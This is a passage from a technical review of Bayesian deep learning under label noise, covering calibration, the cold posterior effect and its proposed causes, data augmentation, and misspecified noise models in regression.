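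In this example, averaging improves calibration but not accuracy. Feng and colleagues studied ordinary training, so their experiments do not show whether a posterior average over a large network would also avoid the collapse.

A known error rate is also enough to estimate clean calibration from noisy test labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes the method for uniform noise. Let ε be the share of wrong labels, k the number of classes and A the clean accuracy within a group of predictions with similar confidence. The accuracy against noisy labels is then

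(1 − ε)A + (1 − A)ε/(k − 1),

where the second term counts wrong predictions that happen to match a wrong label. In the ten-class example ε is 0.36, so a group with a noisy accuracy of 0.52 has a clean accuracy of (0.52 − 0.04)/0.6 = 0.80. The modeller needs only the average error rate in each group and does not have to find the wrong labels.

A fixed matrix cannot describe errors that vary from image to image. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) adds random noise to each class's score and models the label as the class with the highest noisy score. A network predicts the size and pattern of the noise from the image, so the model can learn, for example, which dog breeds annotators tend to confuse. A Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty about the scores, and an ensemble version also estimates uncertainty about the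 weights.

The method outperformed its baselines on some sets of corrupted or unusual images. But it still predicts recorded labels rather than true ones, because its likelihood does not distinguish annotators' mistakes from images that are hard to classify.

### Accuracy and calibration in a solvable model

*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) compares averaging with point estimates in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The classifier's hidden layer has fixed random weights, and training changes only the output weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the two-class labels are so noisy that even a classifier with the true probabilities would be wrong about 33% of the time.

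The point estimate is logistic regression with weight decay. The Bayesian classifier averages over the posterior of the output weights under a Gaussian prior equivalent to the weight decay. With the weight decay that minimised the point estimate's classification error, the two error rates differed by only about 0.00001.

Calibration depended heavily on how the modeller chose the penalty. Choosing the penalty that gave the lowest classification error made both classifiers overconfident. A point estimate tuned for the lowest cross-entropy on new data was better calibrated but less accurate. With almost no penalty, calibration was worst when the network had just enough hidden units to fit every training label. In that case, a confidence of 75% corresponded to a true frequency of 50%.

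The Bayesian approach also lets the modeller choose the penalty without validation data, by finding the prior under which the training labels are most probable, averaged over all weights. The resulting classifier was the best calibrated of the practical methods, and its error rate was very close to that of the point estimate tuned for cross-entropy.

Temperature scaling, which divides a trained classifier's score by a constant chosen on validation data, came close with much less computation. It is unrelated to the posterior temperature. At a stated confidence of 75%, the scaled point estimates were off by about 0.1 percentage points. Scaling the most accurate point estimate gave both the lowest error and very good calibration. The Laplace approximation was less reliable because it always lowered the point estimate's confidence, which helped when the estimate was overconfident but made a well-calibrated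 one worse.

A classifier can be well calibrated on average but give wrong probabilities for individual inputs. For example, it could give 0.75 to two equally common kinds of input whose true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9. Clarté and colleagues therefore also measured how much the best possible prediction varied among inputs to which the classifier gave the same probability. After temperature scaling, this variation was smaller for the point estimate tuned for accuracy than for the one tuned for cross-entropy.

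The theory measures accuracy and calibration only against the true frequencies of the noisy labels. Temperature scaling would not fix the ten-class example, because a temperature chosen on noisy validation labels would leave the 0.64 unchanged. The model also averages only over output weights, and averaging over hidden weights might bring a larger gain in a full network.

### Random labels from overlapping classes

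Labels can be random without being wrong. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) simulated points in a plane from two classes that overlap so much that a perfect classifier would be right only about 74% of the time. The likelihood cannot distinguish this randomness from mislabelling. But these labels are not corrupted versions of clean ones, and the correct probability of a class at each point is how often that class occurs there. Grefsrud et al. knew this frequency exactly and could compare each prediction with it.

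They trained six classifiers on 250 to 10,000 points. Four used neural networks:

- an ensemble of 20 independently trained networks
- a similar ensemble whose training pushed different networks towards different classes
- a network with dropout
- an evidential network, which predicts a distribution over class probabilities

The other two, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, are Bayesian models without a neural network.

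All six were fairly well calibrated where training data were plentiful, and they generally improved with more data. Their ranking changed with the data set and the measure. The researchers stopped training early and chose settings partly for good calibration, so less careful training might have given worse results.

Far from the data, the ReLU networks usually gave probabilities near 1 with almost no uncertainty. Averaging 20 networks did not help, because they nearly always extrapolated to the same extreme. The Gaussian process returned to a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty.

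Grefsrud and colleagues relate this to the choice of prior. After a single label of class 1, a flat prior on the class probability gives an estimate of 2/3. The observed frequency gives an estimate of 1 with no uncertainty, although it is unbiased over repeated data sets. A prior that makes predictions cautious where data are scarce therefore introduces some bias.

The study tests calibration but not whether averaging improves it, because it included neither a sampled neural-network posterior nor a single ordinary network.

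### Swapped labels in simulated DNA

Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) reported evidence on all three claims in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*. They simulated 2,000 DNA sequences for each of six proteins. Each sequence was 150 letters long and contained a short pattern to which its protein binds. They trained a small network to identify the protein from the sequence. For two of the proteins, JUN and MEF2A, they swapped the labels of half the sequences, which made about one in six training labels wrong. They did not change the test labels.

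The researchers compared dropout, an ensemble of ten independently trained networks and a Bayesian neural network. The Bayesian network drew its weights from an approximate distribution fitted by mean-field variational inference. This network and the dropout network each averaged 100 random predictions. The researchers repeated everything with five random seeds, and again with 15% and 30% of the labels swapped between the two proteins. In other work, researchers have sampled the weights with SGLD on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels.

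The uncertainty score for a class is the standard deviation of its probability across the random predictions or ensemble members. The last two columns show the ratio of the typical score after training on wrong labels to the typical score after training on clean labels.

| Labels swapped | Method | Accuracy on clean labels | Rise in uncertainty, swapped classes | Rise in uncertainty, other classes |
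|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Dropout | 0.95 | 52 | 3.7 |
| 15% | Variational | 0.91 | 45 | 3.5 |
| 15% | Ensemble | 0.95 | 20 | 4.9 |
| 30% | Dropout | 0.93 | 45 | 3.2 |
| 30% | Variational | 0.87 | 79 | 8.6 |
| 30% | Ensemble | 0.94 | 28 | 9.2 |
| 50% | Dropout | 0.79 | 74 | 3.2 |
| 50% | Variational | 0.76 | 91 | 9.2 |
| 50% | Ensemble | 0.78 | 28 | 12 |

The variational network was the least accurate at every noise rate, even after longer training meant to bring it level with the others. At a 50% noise rate, the labels do not distinguish the two proteins at all, so the best expected accuracy is (4 + 2 × 0.5)/6 = 0.83. These figures compare averaging methods with one another, so they do not show a gain over a single network.

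With half the labels swapped, the ECE on clean labels was 3.4% for the ensemble, 4.6% for dropout and 5.1% for the variational network. After training on clean labels it was between 1.3% and 1.9%. All three methods became slightly overconfident.

A 50% swap is an unusually easy test of calibration. A classifier that gives each of the two proteins a probability of 0.5 is right half the time, so it is calibrated on clean labels too. With 15% swapped, a classifier that learned the recorded label frequencies exactly would give the correct protein a probability of 0.85 and always be right. Its ECE would be 0.15 on those two classes and 0.05 overall. With 30% swapped, its ECE would be 0.10 overall. The reported ECE values are for the 50% swap, so they do not measure calibration at the lower rates, where learning the recorded frequencies would harm it more.

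#### Which classes became uncertain

All three methods identified the two classes with swapped labels, even when only 15% of the labels in those classes were swapped. But the ranking of the methods depends on how one interprets the score. The scores in the table use all test sequences for every class, and by this measure dropout separates the swapped classes best and the ensemble worst.

Saran and colleagues also calculated each class's score using only the sequences that the model assigned to that class. By this measure, swapping half the labels raised the ensemble's uncertainty about 87-fold for the swapped classes and 1.3-fold for the others, the clearest separation of the three methods. The variational network's uncertainty rose about 39-fold and 3.9-fold, respectively. The researchers therefore do not rank the methods on label noise.

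They also caution that a rise in this score is not necessarily the correct response. Swapped labels are aleatoric noise. With plenty of data and a suitable model, every posterior sample would give each of the two proteins a probability near 0.5, so the samples would disagree little. The large disagreement suggests that the networks were fitting the wrong labels.

Part of the rise would occur even in an exact posterior. Suppose a model counts the labels for one kind of sequence, with a flat prior on the probability of the label "JUN". After 1,000 labels, the posterior variance of this probability is m(1 − m)/1,003, where m is its posterior mean. The standard deviation is 0.001 if all the labels are "JUN" and 0.016 if half of them are. For a given number of labels, it is largest when m is 0.5 and shrinks as m approaches 0 or 1. Grefsrud and colleagues found that the uncertainty of all their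 classifiers roughly followed this pattern.

Mutual information is less sensitive to this effect. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) shows that it depends on both the randomness of the data and the variance of the predictions. In the counting example, the increase in randomness largely cancels the increase in variance, so mutual information rises by only about 18%.

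In the DNA experiment, mutual information rose 16- to 74-fold for the swapped classes. This supports the explanation that the networks fitted wrong labels. However, the networks may also have agreed too closely after training on clean labels, which would exaggerate the rise.

Identifying the affected classes is easier than identifying individual problem sequences. For each class, Saran and colleagues compared the 100 test sequences that each method found most uncertain. After training on clean labels, any two methods shared 71 to 80 of them on average. For the swapped classes, the overlap fell to between 42 and 58. Measuring the rises in the table also requires a model trained on clean labels, which someone with only noisy data does not have.

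### Epistemic uncertainty under uniform noise

In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) tested whether epistemic uncertainty stays steady when only label noise increases. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST uniformly at random, then measured uncertainty on clean test images. Their main networks used a low-rank variational approximation to the posterior, which has fewer parameters than the usual kind, and averaged 50 draws.

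The study divides the percentage change in epistemic uncertainty by the percentage change in aleatoric uncertainty. A ratio of 0 means that label noise left epistemic uncertainty unchanged, and the study treats values above 0.3 as substantial contamination. When the whole network was trained with the variational method, the ratio for mutual information stayed between 0.005 and 0.040. With a frozen pretrained network and a Bayesian output stage on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.74 to 1.83. Label noise can therefore appear as uncertainty about the model when a Bayesian last layer is added to ordinary features.

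A low ratio can still mean a noticeable change in epistemic uncertainty. If aleatoric uncertainty grows tenfold, an increase of 900%, a ratio of 0.02 means that epistemic uncertainty changes by 18%. In the counting example, an exact posterior has a ratio of about 0.002, so good inference should produce a value near zero. But an approximation whose spread never responded to the data would also have a ratio of zero. The low ratios need not conflict with the large rises in the DNA experiment, where aleatoric uncertainty probably rose steeply as well.

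Toure and Stephens also divide epistemic uncertainty among the classes. If a class's probability has mean μ and variance σ² across the draws, its share is σ²/(2μ), and the shares add up to roughly the mutual information. Dividing by μ keeps rare classes from being overlooked. A standard deviation of 0.01 contributes 0.005 when μ is 0.01, but only 0.0001 when μ is 0.5.

These shares could help find mislabelled classes, but the noise experiment did not test this, because it spread the errors evenly over all classes and reported only totals. The experiment's ratio does not measure accuracy or calibration.

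The ratio also depends on the approximation. On Fashion-MNIST it averaged about 0.01 for the low-rank networks, but about 0.1 for both dropout and a variational network without the low-rank restriction. Because the ratio differs tenfold between approximations, the experiment gives little indication of how a sampled posterior would respond to the same noise.

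## Posterior temperature and the amount of label noise

The noise model determines how strongly each training target pulls on the weights. A posterior temperature changes the strength of this pull, and researchers use it in two ways. A cold posterior scales the likelihood and the prior together, with T below 1:

log p_T(w|D) = (1/T)[log p(D|w) + log p(w)] + constant.

A tempered posterior scales only the likelihood:

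log p_λ(w|D) = (1/λ) log p(D|w) + log p(w) + constant.

Setting T or λ to 1 gives Bayes' rule.

The Gaussian log-likelihood divides each squared error by 2σ². With σ fixed, tempering divides it again by λ, which is the same as multiplying the assumed noise variance by λ. With λ = 0.25, an assumed variance of 1 becomes 0.25, which has the same effect as entering every measurement in the data set four times.

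The chemist's example, with one measurement y and a prior variance and noise variance of 1, shows how the two versions differ.

| Posterior for θ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.5y | 0.5 |
| Tempered, λ = 0.25 | 0.8y | 0.2 |
| Cold, T = 0.25 | 0.5y | 0.125 |

Tempering moves the estimate towards the measurement, whereas cooling also makes the prior four times stronger, so it narrows the distribution without moving the estimate. With a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior at temperature T is identical to a tempered one with λ = T and the prior variance multiplied by T. A researcher who also tunes the prior variance can therefore reach the same posteriors with either method.

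If the sampler learns σ along with the weights, as in the molecular experiments of Thaler and colleagues, a low temperature does not reduce the estimated noise. The sampler then fits the weights to the targets as if the noise variance were λσ², but the predictions still include a noise variance of σ².

### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) used a small-batch sampler related to SGLD to draw approximate posterior samples for a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and a text network on the IMDB film reviews. At T = 1, the posterior average predicted worse than one ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy and cross-entropy, and the average still beat the single network at T = 0.0001. Cooling also lowered the ECE. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between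 about 0.01 and 0.2.

Many earlier papers had used low temperatures, often without drawing attention to it. Wenzel and colleagues found one that used T = 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, because of a mistake in its code.

T = 1 is best on average when the noise model, the prior and the sampling are all correct, so if cold posteriors do better, that suggests at least one of the three is wrong. The noise model is the one most closely related to label noise.

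### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes much of the effect to the way people build image data sets. Suppose S people label each image independently, and the makers of the data set keep the image only if all S agree. If the network gives label y a probability of p(y|x,w) for one labeller, the probability that all S choose y is

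p(y|x,w)^S.

The log-likelihood of a kept image is therefore S times the usual one, as in a tempered posterior with λ = 1/S. For example, if each labeller labels a photograph "dog" with probability 0.9 and "wolf" with probability 0.1, three labellers all say "dog" with probability 0.729 and all say "wolf" with probability 0.001. In the other 27% of cases they disagree, and the makers of the dataset discard the photograph. A kept photograph is therefore labelled "dog" with probability 0.999. Counting this label only once in the likelihood greatly understates its reliability.

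The match with tempering is approximate. The discarded images also show where the classes are hard to tell apart, but the modeller usually doesn't have them. The test images have normally gone through the same selection, so the right prediction for them is the probability of a label given that all the labellers agreed. Standard practice uses the single-labeller probability instead.

Aitchison checked the theory on simulated data from a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places a prior directly on functions. With the full likelihood, including the discarded points, λ = 1 was best. With the usual likelihood and only the kept points, the best λ fell as S rose, roughly as 1/S. A small Bayesian neural network showed the same trend. But when the test data included the discarded points, the best λ stayed near 1 even though the training data had been selected. The advantage of a low temperature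 in this simulation therefore came partly from testing on easy cases.

#### Galaxies with and without selection

The Galaxy Zoo 2 project asked about 50 volunteers to classify each image in a large set of galaxies. The project did not select images by how well the volunteers agreed, so Aitchison could create unselected and selected versions. The unselected version had 12,500 random galaxies, and the selected version had the 12,500 with the strongest agreement, while preserving the balance of classes. Each version had 2,500 training and 10,000 test images in nine classes.

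Aitchison sampled an 18-layer network with SGLD, using step sizes that repeatedly fell and rose. Cooling helped on both the selected and the random galaxies, but much more on the selected ones. The test log-likelihood and the error rate both improved by a factor of about three on the selected galaxies, compared with about 20% on the random ones.

This supports the theory, though the selected test images were also easier. The remaining effect on the random galaxies must have another cause. One candidate is the random rotation of images during training, a form of data augmentation.

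#### Fifty labels per image

CIFAR-10H contains about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. For almost half the images, all the annotators agreed. Aitchison trained on these 10,000 images and tested on the 50,000 usual training images with their standard labels. Low temperatures helped a great deal when he used one label per training image, but far less when he used all the labels.

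As Aitchison acknowledges, using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which is very similar to setting λ to 1/50. The experiment shows that a modeller who has all the labels has little need for tempering. It provides weaker evidence that selection caused the original effect, because a stronger likelihood would also help if the prior were poor.

#### Added label noise

The third test is the most relevant to noisy targets. If low temperatures work because nearly every label is right, they should lose their advantage when some labels are made wrong. Aitchison replaced CIFAR-10 labels with noisy ones at several rates and measured test log-likelihood and accuracy over a range of λ.

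With little noise, low temperatures improved both measures. As the noise increased, this advantage disappeared, and then temperatures near 1 did better than much lower ones. The first temperature tested below 1 still gave a small gain, which Aitchison suspects came from compensating for the extra randomness of small-batch gradients. Aitchison does not state whether the test labels were noisy too.

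Aitchison concludes that a poor prior is unlikely to cause cold posteriors, because if it did, label noise should have made little difference. This does not follow, as the chemist's example shows. Suppose the chemist assumes that θ has variance 1 when its true variance is 4, but is right that the noise variance is 1. The best estimate from one measurement y is 4y/5, and the tempered posterior mean is y/(1 + λ), so the best λ is 0.25, and this cold effect comes entirely from the prior.

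If the noise grows while the chemist's model stays the same, the best λ rises. At a noise variance of 4, the best estimate is y/2 and the best λ is 1. At a variance of 8, the best λ is 2. The added noise first removes and then reverses an effect that the prior caused. The CIFAR-10 result therefore shows that the best temperature depends on the amount of label noise, but it does not explain why low temperatures helped on the original labels.

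### Too much assumed noise

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, offer a broader explanation that does not depend on how people selected the images. They argue that common priors for Bayesian neural networks imply too much randomness in the labels. They measure this randomness as the model's probability that a second label for the same image would differ from the first. For one two-class model, this probability was about 2% at T = 1 and 0.4% at T = 0.01. On carefully checked data, the lower figure may be closer to what the modeller believes.

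They found the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. They also studied Gaussian process regression, where they could calculate the posterior exactly. They generated 100 targets with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and fitted them three times, using the correct prior on functions but assuming a different noise level each time.

| Assumed noise standard deviation | Temperature with the best log-likelihood |
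|---|---|
| 1 (too high) | Below 1 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 1 |
| 0.01 (too low) | Above 1 |

Sampling error cannot explain these results, because there was no sampling. In this model, using a temperature T is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian inference with the function's prior variance and the noise variance both multiplied by T. Choosing T on validation data is therefore just a way to estimate those variances.

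The average prediction was the same at every temperature, as in the table for the chemist. Lowering the temperature improved the log-likelihood only by narrowing intervals that were too wide. Anyone who finds that a low temperature helps in such a regression should re-estimate the noise variance, which can also improve the average prediction.

#### A noise setting for class labels

A Gaussian likelihood has an adjustable noise variance, but the usual classification likelihood has no equivalent setting. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, illustrate the consequence using a uniform prior over the probabilities of C classes. After one label, the expected probability of the observed class is only 2/(C + 1), or about 2% with 100 classes.

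Tempering counts the label 1/λ times, which raises the expected probability to

(1 + 1/λ)/(C + 1/λ).

For 100 classes and λ = 0.01, this is 50.5%. A real network has a more complicated prior and shares information between similar images, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size.

The alternative is a noisy Dirichlet model, which keeps λ = 1 and changes the prior on the class probabilities at the training images. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Kapoor and colleagues give every class the same small parameter α, which favours sets where one class has nearly all the probability. After one label, the expected probability of the observed class is

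(1 + α)/(1 + Cα),

which is again 50.5% for 100 classes and α = 0.01. A smaller α expresses more trust in the labels, and a larger one expresses less. In practice, Kapoor and colleagues use a Gaussian approximation to this model, because it is easier to sample.

In CIFAR-10 experiments using SGLD and an 18-layer network, the usual likelihood was most accurate at T = 0.001. The noisy Dirichlet model with α = 0.000001 was about equally accurate at every temperature, and at T = 1 it came close to the best result. This supports the view that the cold posterior was compensating for a likelihood that assumed too much label noise.

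Kapoor and colleagues also added label noise to CIFAR-10 and to Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in more classes. At every noise level, the best temperature or α gave clearly higher accuracy than the usual likelihood at T = 1, and the best setting depended on the noise level. On Tiny ImageNet with heavy noise, the noisy Dirichlet model did much better than tempering.

These results seem to conflict with Aitchison's, where T near 1 was among the best choices under heavy noise. Part of the difference may arise because Kapoor and colleagues report the best of eight temperatures from 0.00001 to 10. These include T = 1, the standard posterior, so tuning could hardly do worse than it. In both studies, no single temperature suited every noise level.

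### Data augmentation

Image networks usually train on randomly flipped or cropped copies of each photograph. Suppose there are K possible copies, and each training step uses one at random. On average, every copy then contributes 1/K of its log-likelihood gradient. Kapoor and colleagues show that a small-batch sampler therefore targets

p(w) ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ p(yᵢ|tⱼ(xᵢ),w)^(1/K),

where tⱼ(xᵢ) is the j-th copy of image i. Compared with a posterior that treats all the copies as separate examples, this one has a likelihood temperature of K.

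Setting λ = 1/K gives every copy full weight, which is usually too much because all the copies share one label. If the K copies were identical, they would add no information and λ = 1 would be right. In the experiments, the best temperature depended on how varied the copies were. Simple flips worked best near T = 1, random crops between 0.01 and 0.1, and a much more varied method needed 0.0001 or less.

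Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation. They also tried two ways of normalising the signals inside the network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46 | 91.12 |
| Batch | No | 86.93 | 85.20 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.47 | 89.63 |
| Filter response | No | 84.27 | 80.84 |

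Cooling improved results when augmentation was used and worsened them when it was not, and cross-entropy showed the same pattern. Augmentation is therefore a major cause of the original CIFAR-10 result. But a cold posterior with augmentation was still the most accurate combination, so T = 1 without augmentation is not necessarily the better choice in practice.

It is also unclear whether a better likelihood for augmented images would remove the advantage of cold posteriors. Nabarro and colleagues built such a likelihood by averaging the network's outputs over the copies of each image, and cold posteriors still did better. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a mathematically valid likelihood can still describe the labels badly, because the people who labelled the images did not look at every copy.

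#### The temperature test with HMC

Augmentation cannot explain the IMDB result, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use it there. Izmailov and colleagues tested the same text network with HMC at temperatures of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. Each run was a single chain with 40 samples after burn-in.

T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, while colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE. The posterior at T = 1 beat both a single network and a deep ensemble on all three measures. Izmailov and colleagues also reran the earlier small-batch code with its default settings and got 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% originally reported. Much of the original IMDB effect may therefore have come from the sampling or its settings.

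Each temperature had only one short chain, so small differences between neighbouring temperatures mean little. The test used the standard reviews and labels. T = 1 was also not the best temperature in every setting. On handwritten digits with random noise added to the test images, HMC at T = 1 lost accuracy much faster than an ordinary network, and cooling to T = 0.001 removed the difference.

### Priors, samplers and combined causes

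In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) used the small-batch sampler to test the main explanations for the cold posterior effect separately. Without data augmentation, they did not find the effect on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of house number photographs. People had checked the labels in both data sets, so ordinary label checking was not enough to produce the effect.

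To simulate stricter selection, they used copies of a trained classifier as labellers and kept only images on which all the copies agreed. Low temperatures helped when they selected both the training and test images this way, but not when they selected only the training images. This result agrees with Aitchison's simulation.

Noci and colleagues then trained on random subsets of SVHN without augmentation. Low temperatures helped, and the benefit grew as the subset shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096. The prior matters more when there are fewer examples, so this trend points to a poor prior. Under Aitchison's theory, the best temperature should have stayed the same, because the number of labellers per image did not change.

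The experiments of Wenzel and colleagues also cast doubt on the prior. Networks drawn from their N(0,1) prior tended to assign nearly all photographs to the same few classes. Changing the prior variance did not remove the cold posterior effect, although these runs used data augmentation.

Noci and colleagues do not expect one simple remedy, since selection, augmentation and small samples could each produce the cold posterior effect alone. Kapoor and colleagues agree that there are several causes but argue that all of them change how much label noise the model assumes. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a cold posterior can improve predictions only if the ordinary posterior underfits. A prior that is too strong, an assumed noise level that is too high and augmentation can all cause underfitting.

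Sampling error seems to be a contributing but not a necessary cause of the benefit from low temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues generated data from small random networks, for which T = 1 should be best, and it was best with both HMC and their small-batch sampler. On the real data, low temperatures helped at every batch size they tried. But cooling can still help a small-batch sampler that spreads too widely by offsetting the extra spread.

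#### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The choice of approximation can matter more than the choice of prior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared several approximations on three image data sets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. Switching between four families of prior made little difference. Mean-field variational inference showed a strong cold posterior effect, while the Laplace approximation gave mixed results.

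The study did not tune the scale of the priors, and none of its methods samples with a Markov chain. Its results are therefore better evidence about the approximations than about the exact posterior. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of predictions, as it did for the difference between two correlated weights in the earlier example. In such cases, cooling reduces this variance.

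Cold posteriors can also help with numerical targets. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the future reward from each possible action in a game. They used a Gaussian likelihood and no augmentation. They tuned the settings for T = 1 on one game from a set of small video games, but lower temperatures still gave higher scores across the set, and T = 0, which reduces the sampler to a regularised point estimate, did better than T = 1.

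Each of these targets combines an observed reward with the network's own estimate of later rewards, so the errors were not independent, and statistical tests frequently rejected a normal distribution for them. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one improved the game scores. These scores also depend on how well the agent explores, so they do not measure prediction error directly.

### When T = 1 is the better choice

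Under heavy label noise, a low temperature counts unreliable labels as if they were almost certain. In the earlier ten-class example, one "dog" label should give "dog" a probability of 0.64 and each other class 0.04. At T = 0.25 the probability of "dog" is

0.64⁴/(0.64⁴ + 9 × 0.04⁴) = 0.9999,

although the prediction is still right only 64% of the time.

T = 1 is preferable when the likelihood implies about the right amount of label noise and the prior and sampling are adequate. Aitchison's noisy-label experiment is consistent with this, because the usual likelihood implied too much noise for clean CIFAR-10 labels, and adding label errors reduced the mismatch. With still more noise, the best temperature can rise above 1, as is common when correcting for a misspecified model.

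The noise rate at which T = 1 becomes best will differ between data sets because it also depends on the prior, the augmentation and the sampler. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature on validation data. If the validation labels are noisy, however, this selects the temperature that gives the best predictions of the recorded labels, as with temperature scaling.

Tuning the temperature cannot replace a correct model of the label errors. Dividing the log-likelihood by a constant does not move its peak, so with unlimited data the ten-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.64 at any fixed temperature. Temperature matters when the data leave substantial uncertainty about the weights.

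The noisy-label experiment also does not show that a posterior average beats a good point estimate. Aitchison compared different temperatures of the same sampler but did not include a separately tuned network or a deep ensemble. As λ approaches zero, the prior loses its influence and the samples approach weights that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. A single network might also beat such weights if stronger weight decay or earlier stopping kept it from fitting the errors.

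The likelihood temperature also affects point estimates. In a separate experiment, Aitchison found that tempering the likelihood strongly improved a single network's accuracy and log-likelihood. For one network, a lower λ means weaker weight decay, so this gain does not come from averaging.

Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, directly compared tempered posteriors with a point estimate, using Laplace approximations around trained networks on four image data sets. The coldest posterior, which is almost the same as the point estimate, nearly always had the best accuracy. Some temperatures improved the ECE but lowered accuracy on every data set except Fashion-MNIST. The best temperature for log-likelihood was below, at or above 1, depending on the data set.

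Pitas and Arbel also found that accuracy at a given temperature depended on which trained network the approximation was centred on, even though the labels and the likelihood were the same. They conclude that temperature does more than correct the assumed label noise. This is convincing for the Laplace approximation, but an exact posterior has no such centre. An approximation around one network also leaves out other regions of parameter space that fit the data well, and these may provide much of the benefit of averaging. Pitas and Arbel also did not test the effect of adding label noise.

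## What happens when the noise model is wrong

A posterior temperature changes how much the training targets count, but not the form of noise that the model assumes. If that form is wrong, the posterior still narrows as data accumulate, but around the wrong distribution. Wu and Martin (2020) explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* that, under suitable conditions, the posterior concentrates on the member of the assumed family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. Drawing more posterior samples only brings the prediction closer to this wrong distribution.

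### One assumed noise level where there are two

Suppose the targets have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 at half the inputs and 1.5 at the other half, but the model assumes the same noise everywhere. With enough data, a flexible network learns the true function. The learned noise variance is the mean squared residual, as in the molecular experiments. *Variational Variance* (2020) sets out this general result. Here the variance is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25, so the model learns a standard deviation of 1.118 and gives 95% intervals of ± 2.19 at every input.

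| Inputs | True noise | Correct 95% interval | Coverage of ± 2.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet half | 0.5 | ± 0.98 | Almost 100% |
| Noisy half | 1.5 | ± 2.94 | 86% |
| All | 0.5 or 1.5 | ± 0.98 or ± 2.94 | 93% |

The pooled coverage is only two percentage points too low, which hides larger errors in each half of the data. In the low-noise half, the intervals are more than twice as wide as they should be, and in the noisy half they miss 14% of new targets instead of 5%. The average log-likelihood falls from −1.28 with the right noise levels to −1.53, but a modeller would notice this only by comparing the model with a better one.

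The wrong noise model also wastes data. If all n measurements are of the same constant, their equally weighted average has a variance of 1.25/n. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its true noise variance reduces this to 0.45/n, so the model with one noise level needs 2.8 times as many measurements for the same accuracy.

The epistemic uncertainty can also be wrong. Wu and Martin cite a proof that the true coverage of a posterior's intervals can be arbitrarily far below the nominal level. For example, suppose a line through the origin is fitted to data whose less noisy half lies at x = 1 and whose noisier half lies at x = 3. The posterior variance of the slope is about 0.25/n, but the actual variance of the estimated slope across data sets is 0.41/n. The 95% interval for the slope then covers the truth only 87% of the time, however large n is. If the two halves swap positions, coverage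 is 99.9%.

### Noiseless points in a linear regression

In these examples the average prediction still approaches the true function. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case where it stays far from that function until there is a lot of data. Their model is ordinary linear regression, and its only error is assuming that the noise variance is constant.

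Each example has 50 input variables, drawn independently from N(0,1), and the target is

y = 0.1(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + ε.

The other 46 variables are irrelevant. The candidate models use the first p variables, with p from 0 to 50. The posterior averages over p, the coefficients and a single noise variance, under a prior that favours small p.

In the control experiment, the noise variance is 1/40 for every example. In the main experiment, each example has an equal chance of being noiseless, with all inputs and the target exactly zero, or having noise variance 1/20. The average noise variance is still 1/40, and every model with at least four variables still contains the true function, which passes exactly through the noiseless points.

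Over 30 runs, the standard posterior did very well in the control experiment and very badly in the main one, where it gave most of its probability to models with far too many variables and was overconfident about its accuracy. With up to about 100 examples, its squared error on new targets was about three times the minimum of 1/40, while always predicting zero would have given 1.8 times the minimum.

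The posterior recovered with much more data, but recovery took longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. In the control experiment, the extra variables did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from the simulation that the posterior might never recover with an unlimited supply of variables, though a simulation cannot prove this.

#### Why the posterior prefers complex models

A model with 50 coefficients can fit 50 noisy points exactly. The noiseless points do not constrain this fit, because their inputs are all zero and the coefficients have no effect there. The model's residuals are small, so it learns a small noise variance and gives the noiseless points a very high probability density. At other inputs, uncertainty about the many coefficients still makes the predictions wide. The posterior average therefore behaves as if the noise varied with the input, because epistemic uncertainty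 replaces the missing aleatoric uncertainty.

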